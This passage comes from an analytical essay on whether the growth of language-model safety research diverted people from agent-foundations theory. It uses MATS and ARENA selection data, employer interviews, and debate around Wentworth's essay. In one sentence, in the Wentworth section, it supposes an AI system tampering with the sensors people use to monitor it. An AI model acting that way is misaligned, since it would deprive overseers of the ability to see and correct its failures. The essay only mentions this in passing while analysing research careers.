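The people diverted from theory may also have come from a small part of the intake. If 15 per cent of the entrants had advanced mathematical training, for instance, that would be 48 people, and the 8 diverted from theory would be one in six of them. A diversion ratio that looks negligible across all entrants could therefore be quite large among mathematicians, so it is important to know what the entrants had studied.

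### What entrants had studied and done before

The best records come from training programmes, above all MATS. Growth of 320 FTEs over three years averages a little more than 100 a year, and MATS took 63 people in the winter of 2023–24 alone, so its participants are a large part of the intake. They are also a selected group, since MATS accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants that winter, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of theirs.

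Of the 63, 28 per cent had or were studying for a doctorate, 30 per cent a master's and 38 per cent a bachelor's degree, while 3 per cent had not been to college. Almost half were still students. MATS found a similar mixture when it separately surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered (a response rate of 46 per cent), 40 per cent had at most a bachelor's degree, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a doctorate.

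Applicants to MATS became more highly qualified over the four cohorts before summer 2026. The share at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44 to 35 per cent, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The table on that page does not support the accompanying commentary, which describes the opposite trend. Only the latest cohort has a low doctoral share, and its figures add up to 75 per cent, so some of the data must be missing.

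The other main source is ARENA, a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills for language-model safety. In autumn 2024, ARENA took 33 people from about 350 applicants. Ten had more than four years' experience as software engineers, and four had a doctorate or were working towards one. Of the 28 participants in spring 2025, 11 had or were pursuing doctorates in technical fields, and only four were full-time engineers. Eight were already alignment researchers. The organisers suggest that this unintended shift happened because they gave more weight to previous engagement with AI safety.

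This evidence fits the view that language-model safety brought in software engineers who would not have become theorists, though the 2024 course fits it much better than the 2025 one. Both programmes also select for people who can program. ARENA sets a coding test, and programming skill is one of its main selection criteria. MATS paid an outside company to test some applicants for its experimental projects, and 40 per cent of those MATS accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. A strong mathematician with little programming experience would have had a poor chance of getting into either programme, so such people are probably rarer among participants than among people interested in AI safety.

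None of these records shows how many entrants were mathematicians. MATS reports the level of people's degrees but not the subject, so a doctorate in machine learning counts the same as one in algebra. ARENA lists pure mathematics among its participants' fields in 2025 but gives no number. If known, the share of entrants with advanced mathematical training would narrow the range of plausible diversion ratios more than any other single figure.

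ARENA's participants estimated that learning the whole course alone would have taken about ten weeks in 2024 and about nine in 2025, much less than the year of retraining that a switch between fields might seem to require. But they could already program, and most knew something about neural networks. Before the 2025 course, participants rated their own knowledge of the fundamentals at 6.8 out of 10. The course also covers only the basics, and someone who finishes it is still well short of being an independent researcher.

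### What entrants would otherwise have done

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS did not exist. The most common answers were:

| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
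| Taking classes | 13% |

More than a third of the MATS scholars, about 23 people, would have done alignment research anyway. MATS did not ask what kind. Some might have spent the winter proving theorems about agents, but others would have run experiments on language models at home, and one wrote of doing similar research with less mentorship. The 21 per cent who would have worked at technology companies are better evidence that MATS brought new people into the field, since they would have done no alignment research that winter.

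MATS also asked what people would have done that winter without the program, but to estimate the diversion ratio it needed to ask what they would do if language-model safety didn't exist or paid much less. Without MATS, people would still have had plenty of other ways into experimental work. Two of the quoted answers mention Astra (another fellowship in Berkeley) or research with a university supervisor. The answers cover only one winter, and someone who would have spent it taking classes might have gone on to a career in either field, or in neither.

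The survey of 72 alumni contains slightly more relevant evidence, although it was not looking for it. Asked whether MATS had harmed their career, one person replied that without the programme they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations. They added that programming skills would not have been useful for ARC, which suggests that they had moved to ARC's mathematical work and not to experiments on language models. If so, the only recorded case of someone giving up agent foundations would be a move within alignment theory. Another respondent described their current work as "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, so the programme also led at least one person towards theory. MATS published only a selection of comments, so it is impossible to calculate a rate from them.

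MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The survey covers jobs, publications and funding after the programme. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, so the survey could easily miss someone who tried experimental research, disliked it and went back to mathematics.

Most of these people probably did not come to MATS for the pay. Summer 2023 alumni received $40 an hour, but said they would have come for $13.50 on average, and about a third would have come for nothing. Dovetail's $25 an hour for theory was well above that average. These answers come from people who had already taken part and valued the experience, and what someone will accept for eight weeks is a poor guide to what they want from a career. Still, the answers suggest that newcomers who passed over theory at this stage had reasons other than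 the stipend, such as the available mentors or job prospects afterwards.

MATS affects what newcomers can choose, because it picks mentors first and then finds scholars to suit them. The number of places depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. In that winter's programme, 52 per cent of the scholars' final presentations involved interpretability. MATS had about 60 scholars in a field that it put at about 500 technical researchers, so it worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind might shift the make-up of the whole field, and it planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability. The mentors did include some theorists, among them Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the work on the learning theory of agents, but newcomers who wanted to do theory had fewer mentors to choose from.

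Some potential theorists may also have gone to work on making AI more capable instead of safer. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, far faster than technical AI safety as a whole. Only one of the 72 MATS alumni reported working on AI capabilities, although people who had left AI safety may have been less likely to answer. Any potential theorists who joined AI companies to work on capabilities would have done so even if language-model safety had not grown.

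No published survey of entrants lists theory separately among the things they might otherwise have done. Applicants to MATS in 2026 could choose theory as one of several tracks, but their choices show what they were willing to do, not what they would otherwise have done. Even a well-worded survey question would need far more respondents than these programmes have in a single cohort. If 2.5 per cent of entrants would otherwise have been theorists, a group of 63 would contain one or two of them on average, with a one-in-five chance of containing none. Finding none would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as 4.6 per cent, or 15 of 320 entrants. That is nearly twice the number McAleese found working on agent foundations.

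## Whether applicants to one training programme sought both kinds of work

MATS asked applicants to its summer 2026 cohort which kinds of research interested them, and they could choose both experiments and theory. Their answers give some idea of how many people trying to enter the field were open to both.

MATS (2026) examined its selection process in 31 short analyses, dated 10 May and meant to help choose the autumn cohort. The website that hosts them lists no author or publisher, and MATS's main site does not seem to link to it. But the analyses use applicants' records and mentors' ratings of earlier fellows, and include advice for the next round, so they almost certainly come from MATS staff or someone working for them. An AI model probably did part of the work, since the notes to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refer to a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds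 instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The commentary contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are probably more reliable.

MATS dropped the word "theory" from its name at about the time it was choosing this cohort, but it kept a Theory track. The old name, "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", still appeared on 24 November 2025 in DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an advertisement on a mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms. By 18 March 2026, LessWrong's *MATS Program* gave the name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security".

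### Three stages of selection

At stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and ticked the research tracks that interested them, with no limit on the number. The five tracks were Empirical (which covers most of language-model safety), Theory, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, and Compute Infrastructure. MATS had shortened the form and told applicants that most people finished it in one or two hours, so ticking another track took almost no extra effort. A language model then screened out about a tenth of the applicants for clearly falling below a minimum standard.

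Stage 2 made the largest cut, removing about 60 per cent of the remaining applicants. A language model graded each application against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into a general score that largely determined who advanced. At stage 3, people applied to particular streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. The mentors tested or interviewed some of these applicants and ranked the ones they wanted. Mentors ranked 189 people for at least one stream, and MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

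### The smallest possible overlap

The counts in the first three columns below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| | All tracks | Empirical | Theory | Smallest possible overlap | As a share of Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 | 167 | 24% |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 638 | 229 | 63 | 28% |
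| Appeared in a mentor's ranking | 189 | 147 | 75 | 33 | 44% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 | 17 | 47% |

Anyone who ticked both Empirical and Theory appears in both columns. MATS does not give the number of these people, and the records that would settle it don't seem to be public. But the two tracks had 1,683 and 687 applicants, which adds up to 2,370, and only 2,203 people applied. At least 167 people must therefore have ticked both. If $E$ and $T$ are the numbers in the two tracks and $N$ is the number of people at that stage, the overlap is at least

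$$E + T - N.$$

At least 24 per cent of the people who applied to do theory were also willing to be considered for experimental work. Among those who received an offer, at least 17 of 36 were.

The true overlap is probably much larger than 167, which would require all 520 applicants who left Empirical unticked to have ticked Theory. Many of them were probably interested only in policy, since the two policy and governance tracks had 445 and 373 applicants. If half of the 520 had ticked neither Empirical nor Theory, then 427 of the Theory applicants, or 62 per cent, would also have ticked Empirical. If Theory applicants were as likely as applicants in general to tick Empirical, the figure would be 76 per cent. An overlap of 100 per cent would also be consistent with the table.

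But applicants ticked only about 1.6 of the five tracks on average, for a total of 3,465 ticks. If everyone ticked at least one track, at least 941 people must have ticked exactly one.

The minimum share rises from 24 per cent of Theory applicants to 47 per cent of those with offers because mentors ranked relatively few people from outside the Empirical track, so fewer of the remaining Theory applicants could have left Empirical unticked. The table cannot show whether mentors preferred people who were open to both kinds of work, since a true overlap of 60 per cent at every stage would produce the same counts.

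The stage 3 minimum is the least certain of the four, because MATS counted that stage in more than one way. The table gives 804 people, apparently based on the furthest stage recorded for each applicant. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059, counting everyone who applied to at least one stream, and MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives only about 600. The numbers of people in mentors' rankings are consistent across analyses.

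The count of 1,059 gives a second way to estimate the overlap. Of the 1,059 people, 538 had ticked neither Theory nor Compute Infrastructure, so the other 521 had ticked at least one of them. Only 268 of the 1,059 had not ticked Empirical, so at least 253 of the 521 (49 per cent) had ticked it. Some of the 521 had ticked Compute Infrastructure but not Theory. If they numbered no more than 100 (the narrower count has 69 Compute Infrastructure applicants at this stage), at least 36 per cent of the Theory applicants had also ticked Empirical, compared with the minimum of 28 per cent in the table.

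### What a tick shows

The same counts show that at least 996 of the 1,683 Empirical applicants, or 59 per cent, did not tick Theory. This minimum assumes that every Theory applicant also ticked Empirical. Among Empirical applicants with offers, at least 71 of 107 did not tick Theory. These people could have expressed an interest in theory with almost no extra effort, but did not. This supports the view that language-model safety mostly attracted people who would never have become theorists.

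Crowding out is still possible, because agent foundations is so small. By McAleese's headcount, a diversion ratio of about 2.5 per cent would have been enough to halve the field. Among the 107 Empirical applicants with offers, that ratio amounts to about three people. At least 17 of the 107 had ticked both tracks, and the ratio would reach that level if one in six of those 17 would otherwise have gone into agent foundations. Some applicants who didn't tick Theory might also have done so if the field had more jobs to offer afterwards.

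The Theory track at MATS also covers much more than agent foundations. In May 2026 it included a stream on agent foundations under Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. It also included ARC's mathematical work on neural networks and streams on methods for taking networks apart, securing AI systems, and whether AI systems have moral status. A philosopher with no mathematics could tick Theory for the moral status stream. Somebody who wanted to study the inner workings of language models could tick both Theory and Empirical without being interested in two different kinds of work. It is therefore possible that nobody who ticked both was interested in agent foundations.

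One stream in the track recruited from both groups for a single project, which applied singular learning theory to the safety of neural networks. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how learning systems settle on solutions. Applicants for the experimental side needed roughly the engineering skills of an ARENA graduate, while those for the theoretical side needed research experience in a subject such as mathematics or theoretical physics. Everyone had to be willing to run some experiments. The MATS description of the track for autumn 2026 includes another stream whose papers often pair a theorem with an experiment. Work like this probably accounts for a good part of the overlap. If so, agent foundations and experimental work overlap less than the Theory figures suggest.

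A tick also shows interest, not ability. Applicants can tick Theory without ever having written a proof, or Empirical without ever having trained a model. A place in a mentor's ranking is better evidence of ability, but only for the work in that mentor's stream, and MATS does not report which track each ranking or offer came from. All 17 people in the smallest possible overlap might have received offers from experimental streams. Mentors would then have confirmed that they could run experiments, but nobody would have tested whether they could do theory.

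Of the 75 Theory applicants whom mentors ranked, an unusually high 52 per cent (39) went on the waiting list, compared with 27 per cent of ranked Empirical applicants. Theory streams may have found more good people than they had places for, in which case theory groups could replace some of the people they lose to experimental work. But the same pattern would arise if experimental mentors had ranked the waitlisted Theory applicants near the bottom of their lists.

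All of these people had already decided to apply to an AI safety programme, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent had applied to MATS before. The sample leaves out mathematicians who have never considered working on AI safety and committed theorists who approach a theory group directly, so the overlap among everyone with suitable training could be very different. But the people who matter most for crowding out are those choosing a direction within AI safety, and MATS's applicants represent them fairly well.

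### A better measure that MATS could publish

Most people who reached stage 3 applied to many streams. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that 594 of the 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream applied to six or more, and that the 82 who applied to the most averaged 26.5 each. Applicants could also rank their streams. Of the 108 people who accepted a place, 40 got their first choice, but 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower.

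These preference lists are close to what an estimate of the diversion ratio requires. Economists studying books asked people for a second choice after their first. MATS could take everyone whose first choice was an experimental stream, remove all the experimental streams from their lists, and see which stream came next. Some lists would then start with an agent foundations stream and others with a policy stream. Others would be empty, which would suggest that the person had no interest in MATS without experiments. The result would cover only choices within MATS, and someone with an empty list might become a theorist elsewhere. But it would be better evidence about applicants' alternatives than the ticks are, and MATS already has the data.

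### How much mathematics mentors wanted

The general score gave mathematics little weight. For Empirical applicants, research skills made up 50 per cent of the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The technical share consisted of machine-learning engineering (17.5 per cent of the whole score), software engineering (10.5 per cent) and mathematics (7 per cent).

A pure mathematician could also lose marks on research. MATS reduced the research mark by 15 per cent if an applicant's experience was adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 40 per cent if it was distant. An algebraist with excellent papers would presumably have counted as distant from most language-model work. For someone with an otherwise perfect research mark, the 40 per cent reduction would remove 20 per cent of the maximum total score, almost three times what perfect marks in mathematics could add.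 Some strong mathematicians who wanted to do experiments may therefore have been rejected at stage 2, before any mentor looked at their applications.

Mentors seem to have given mathematics more weight than it had in the original score. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* used 480 Empirical applicants with complete marks to calculate which weights would best predict the mentors' rankings. The weight on mathematics rose from 7 to 23 per cent, and the weight on machine-learning engineering fell to zero. The cut at stage 2 may explain some of this, because applicants with weak research could pass it by being very good engineers. Among those who passed, high engineering marks would then tend to go with weaknesses elsewhere. The new weights were also only slightly better at predicting the rankings. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, they put the ranked one higher about 71 per cent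 of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the original weights.

The demand for mathematics differed sharply between kinds of language-model safety research. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* grouped the experimental streams into families and used logistic regression to estimate how each mark affected an applicant's chance of being ranked. The three families with enough data were interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control and oversight (supervising models that might misbehave).

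| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| People in the rankings | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The weights are per standard deviation. Between two applicants to interpretability streams with the same marks for everything else, one who scored a standard deviation higher in mathematics had $e^{1.16}$, or about 3.2, times the odds of appearing in a ranking. The odds were 0.9 times as high in capability evaluations, which is practically no effect, and about 1.2 times as high in control and oversight.

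MATS's commentary describes the mathematics weight for control and oversight as strongly negative, but in the table it is slightly positive. The commentary may refer to an earlier version of the analysis, because MATS's summary of the results also describes what a "foundational/misc" family valued, and the table has no weights for that family.

The estimates are imprecise. Only 325 of the 604 applicants to interpretability streams had complete marks, and the regression excluded the rest. Fewer than half of all the Empirical applicants whom mentors ranked had complete marks. If the same was true in interpretability, the weight of +1.16 depends on about 18 successful applicants, far too few to estimate five weights accurately. The small difference between −0.11 and +0.15 could easily be due to chance. The interpretability weight is large enough that mathematics probably did help there, though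 perhaps by much less than a factor of three.

MATS also left out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream, which chose its own trainees through a five-week online trial for about 32 candidates. Nanda's judgement differed considerably from the general score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of Nanda's trainees had failed stage 2, but 8 of those 14 still appeared in a ranking. It is unclear whether Nanda gave more weight to mathematics than other mentors did, although DMANET was a natural place to advertise for people who are good at mathematics.

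If interpretability teams want mathematicians but teams working on capability evaluations or control mostly do not, the growth of interpretability is much more likely than the growth of the other two fields to have drawn potential recruits away from theory. Interpretability had only about a fifth of the FTEs in McAleese's count for 2025, so most of the growth in technical AI safety may have had little effect on the supply of theorists. Mathematicians choosing interpretability would also fit the evidence that scientists who change direction usually stay close to what they know, since they can go on using mathematics there.

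Programming tests may have kept some mathematicians out of experimental work unnecessarily. MATS let 14 people into stage 3 mainly because they scored in the top tenth on an outside company's coding test, and it had no similar route for outstanding mathematicians. In three cohorts, MATS found that coding scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well mentors later rated their work. This suggests that being an exceptional programmer added little. It does not show that a mathematician who cannot program would do fine, because mentors rated only people who got in, and nearly all of them could program well. The analysis recommended that MATS rely less on the test from autumn 2026, which would make it easier for mathematicians with modest programming skills to enter language-model safety.

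## What employers and research leaders say the work requires

MATS has also asked employers what kinds of people they need. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews held in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting between half an hour and two hours. The interviewees, who were all promised anonymity, included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a follow-up, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study.

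Neither report gives the number of interviewees who held each opinion. Many of the interviewees do the hiring, so the interviews are good evidence about who gets hired. They are weaker evidence about which people the research most needs, because existing organisations mostly want help with plans they already have. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking these organisations how many original thinkers they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

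### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The 2024 report sorts researchers into three types. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link experimental work with theory and choose experiments based on their own ideas about the problem. Iterators are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use each one to decide what to try next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do it but are most useful as managers and communicators. These types are loose, and yams and colleagues think people's abilities tend to converge as they gain experience.

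Different organisations wanted different types:

| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next most wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

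Academics also mainly wanted iterators, though they rated connectors more highly than the companies did. In a comment under the report, yams recalled many interviewees asking for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. Connectors would then make up 2 or 3 per cent of the new staff.

The companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted very good programmers because their researchers work in enormous codebases. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's ideas and needed people to carry them out. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that its most important vacancy was for managers, and that research engineers mattered more than the report suggested. Even if the objection is right, it does not increase the demand for theorists.

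This evidence fits the view that language-model safety mostly brought in people who would never have done theory. According to yams and colleagues, iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as engineers. Teichman's interviews add a group even less likely to have come from theory, the people who build safety measures into AI companies' products. The companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ.

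An iterator from outside the field might need six months or more of extra training, but yams and colleagues call it nearly impossible to hire connectors from the general population, because by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is doing a lot of it. Organisations that want connectors must therefore recruit from the small group of people who already think about AI safety, where theory groups also find most of their recruits.

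Even so, more aspiring connectors applied to MATS and similar programmes than employers seemed to want, though the report gives no figures for this surplus. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people had ideas that were not good enough.

If many of these applicants were capable, groups looking for conceptual thinkers could easily have replaced the people they lost. But the applicants also had good reasons to become iterators. MATS decided to favour iterators in its own selection, and funders preferred proposals on a few established topics to new agendas. Language-model safety could therefore have drawn away people who wanted to do theory but ran experiments because a funder would pay for them. The interviewers did not find out what happened to the surplus applicants, so we can't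 tell how many made this switch.

### Why a connector need not be an alignment theorist

Most connectors can design and run experiments themselves, according to yams and colleagues, so the surplus of connectors is not a surplus of alignment theorists. Of the report's four examples of connectors, Paul Christiano and Alex Turner have done theoretical work, but Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger lead teams that run experiments on language models.

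Not every alignment theorist is a connector, either. A mathematician who spends years proving theorems within someone else's framework may never start a research agenda. That person works much like an iterator, but writes proofs instead of running experiments. An organisation that does mathematics might still want such a person even if it has enough connectors.

In their study, yams and colleagues concentrated on theory with a strong foundation in experiments because that was where the jobs and funding were. They write in a footnote that they believe there are few opportunities for people pursuing other kinds of theory. This is their most direct evidence about alignment theorists, but it concerns the number of jobs, not whether theorists could do experimental work. Their organisation, MATS, still had "theory" in its name in 2024 and had no obvious reason to understate the number of theory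 jobs.

### The forecast that AI will change which skills are scarce

In late 2025 employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the everyday experimental work. They also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to run experiments. The 2024 interviewees had not agreed on any such trend.

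The forecast draws on employers' experience with AI coding tools. Senior engineers notice and correct an AI system's bad program designs, while junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite all of it. Senior people were already scarce because each can supervise only a few newcomers, so employers had become very selective. They relied mainly on references from people who had worked with the candidate.

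MATS trains junior researchers, so its forecast that demand for them will fall goes against its own interests, which makes the forecast a little more credible. But forecasts like this have no track record yet. A reader who asked how well the 2024 report had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked.

In the 2024 report, "connector" meant somebody who links experiments and theory, but MATS now describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms. According to the reply to the same reader, companies were looking for a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least for iterators with exceptional research taste, meaning good judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. An agent foundations researcher with no interest in language models would not fit that description, so the forecast does not imply that employers will want more alignment theorists.

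AI systems could make it easier to move between the two kinds of research. A mathematician who can leave most of the programming to an AI system needs less retraining to run experiments, and an engineer could attempt theory with one that writes proofs. Both would still need research taste. If taste carries over from one field to the other, the two talent pools will largely merge. It may not carry over, since the 2024 interviewees thought that connectors developed their judgement through years of reading and arguing about AI safety in particular.

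### Wentworth's argument about hard problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the theorist John Wentworth offers a different explanation of who does what. The essay starts from the premise that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth links to arguments for this premise rather than making them, and asks how the field got that way.

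Wentworth imagines two new computer science graduates from a middling university, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge it. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets modest results, feels that he is making progress, and continues, and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth argues that this pattern, repeated across the field, leaves most researchers working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

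Something similar can happen to whole research agendas. Wentworth suggests that the head of an AI company who wants to build powerful AI first will adopt the ideas of whichever safety thinker seems to allow it.

Another newcomer, Carol, never really starts on the hard problem. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would make its failures invisible. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. She finds a reason for this only afterwards, perhaps that the easier work will help with near-term AI. Wentworth admits that this is speculation about other people's minds and that they would find it unfair.

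In Wentworth's experience, some people do see how to begin, most notably physicists. Wentworth thinks the work takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, does not usually provide them. The degree itself is not essential, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate one. But the field had recruited mainly through effective altruism student clubs, whose members were mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth would rather recruit physicists and have them form a largely separate community.

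### What the argument implies about the talent pool

In the story, Alice and Bob come from the same pool. They have similar degrees, and either could have chosen the other's topic. The claim about physics postdocs implies that the pools are mostly separate at a high level of skill, because most people who run experiments could not have succeeded at the hard problems however long they tried. A physicist could probably still learn to run experiments.

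An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 200 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and one in twenty has the skill to succeed at the hard ones. Anyone who studied them in their first month would find all 200 interchangeable. Of the 100 who start on hard problems, 95 give up and 5 stay. Of the 100 who start on easy problems, only 5 would have succeeded at the hard ones, so the diversion ratio is at most 5 per cent. Those five would still have doubled the number working on the hard problems.

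Wentworth's story is only partly about crowding out. Alice gives up because she has made no progress, and she doesn't join language-model safety afterward. She would have given up even if nobody had studied language models. Carol's case is closer to crowding out, because it depends on her having easier work to turn to and colleagues who approve of it. But theory loses something only if Carol is one of the few who could have succeeded at it.

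The selection process could also remove some of those few. After a year without results, a theorist who will never succeed looks much the same to a funder as one who will succeed in the fifth year. If funders treat both as failures while experimenters produce something every few months, theory will lose some able researchers.

Wentworth's distinction between hard and easy problems is different from the distinction between theory and experiment. Theorists have worked on both eliciting latent knowledge and debate, and *The Field of AI Alignment* says that people other than theorists can make headway. The essay is therefore indirect evidence about agent foundations. It gives no data on how many people started on hard problems or what became of them, and Wentworth wants more people to do the kind of research he does.

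### Replies to Wentworth

One reply came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that Wentworth had praised as a rare good example. Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that theory was neglected and possibly crucial, but thought it silly to dismiss everything else, arguing that any well-grounded theory of deep learning would require experiments and that theory would succeed, if at all, by engaging with quite ordinary work on current systems. On this view, a good theorist needs to understand experiments, so the two kinds of research should share more people than Wentworth suggests, and a separate community of physicists would reduce that overlap.

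Gietelink Oldenziel also worried that antagonising other researchers would make it harder to win support for agent foundations. As the organiser of a theory conference, he has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the rest of the field. But he could have simply accepted Wentworth's compliment, and his criticism is more persuasive because it comes from an ally.

Another participant granted that work on current systems was valuable but thought that one more researcher would now do more good in theory. This person shared Wentworth's concern that work on current systems would crowd out theory, making it harder for theory to attract talent and money. The participant gave no example of anyone who had left or passed over theory for this reason.

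Several readers questioned the comparison with physics postdocs. One thought the main requirements were originality, good independent judgement and a willingness to stay confused for years, noting that Einstein took about a decade to develop one of his theories. Wentworth answered that physicists' main advantage was knowing a lot of applied mathematics. People usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the methods that worked there. In principle, people could learn most of this mathematics on their own, but many who try lose motivation.

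These descriptions lead to quite different estimates of the talent pool. If the work depends on applied mathematics, thousands of new physicists and mathematicians qualify each year, as do an unknown number of self-taught people. But the number of doctorates is a poor guide to the size of the pool if the rare quality is patience with confusion. MATS's records suggest that interpretability mentors preferred applicants with strong mathematics, but MATS did not try to measure patience.

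### Whether working mathematicians could take up agent foundations

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were proving important theorems, and many mathematicians were reconsidering their careers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) describes a meeting of leading mathematicians at OpenAI's offices that August to discuss what would be left for human experts to do. An academic mathematician had already written in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that colleagues feared for their jobs and that senior researchers were leaving for AI companies, some without having spent five minutes thinking about whether AI could cause human extinction.

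When careers in pure mathematics become less attractive, alignment theory becomes more attractive by comparison, but so does every other job open to a mathematician. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Xiaoyu He, another mathematician writing about the same events, who calls academia a primary source of people for AI companies and many unsolved safety problems "substantively mathematical". The original post in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* aimed mainly to persuade colleagues not to join the AI companies, and its author called recruiting them to alignment a "stretch goal". Ordinary AI development may draw more of these mathematicians away from theory than language-model safety does. However, Jacob Tsimerman joined OpenAI to work on safety just after winning the Fields Medal.

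Some people in the discussion doubted that mathematicians could usefully take up agent foundations. One thought that many of its problems were either badly defined or too hard. The field has involved proofs about arbitrary programs from the beginning, but programs vary so much that very little can be proved about them in general. Other problems do not yet have a mathematical form. For example, a program choosing between two actions may need to evaluate what would happen if it took the one that it logically cannot take. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of this impossible case, and philosophical work is needed to decide what properties the definition should have before anyone can prove theorems about it.

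A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these problems agreed. This is only one person's opinion, but it is useful because theory groups would need to recruit people like this. Another participant, who had been away from the field for a couple of years, thought that alignment was more a philosophical problem than a mathematical one and that directing newcomers to the important parts did not work, and joked about how conceited this sounded. People who have spent years on a problem with little success do have some reason to believe that hardly anyone else could solve it.

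If the sceptics are right, very few mathematicians belong to the talent pool for agent foundations, so language-model safety could not have taken many people from it. But those few would be very hard to replace.

Others in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* replied that several groups could use mathematicians immediately. They named ARC, Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory of agents, the mathematical work funded by the British research agency ARIA, and Resolution, a new organisation whose learning theory team reportedly had more applicants than it could handle. Only Kosoy's programme clearly belongs to agent foundations, so a mathematician who joined one of the others might become an alignment theorist without entering that field.

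### Levine's invitation

Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) presents eight open problems meant to be accessible to working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. Levine arranges them by branch of mathematics so that readers can go straight to their own.

The problem from logic shows that at least part of agent foundations can be made exact. It concerns a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Christiano and five co-authors showed in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate, even though it seems that each would get stuck waiting for a proof about the other.

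Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof. If such a proof exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes $\varphi$ true. The FairBots' system of arithmetic can itself prove this implication, $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 states that

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } \vdash \varphi,$$

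where $\vdash$ means that the system proves what follows. So the system proves that both cooperate, and they do.

A real program cannot search through proofs of unlimited length. Levine therefore asks how long the proof of $\varphi$ might have to be if the proof of the implication is $k$ symbols long. A logician could start working on this question right away, without any opinion about the dangers of AI.

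Such problems do not refute the sceptics. Levine selected them partly for being well defined, so they are not a fair sample of what agent foundations needs. Somebody else had already thought of programs that cooperate on the basis of proofs, which was the difficult philosophical step.

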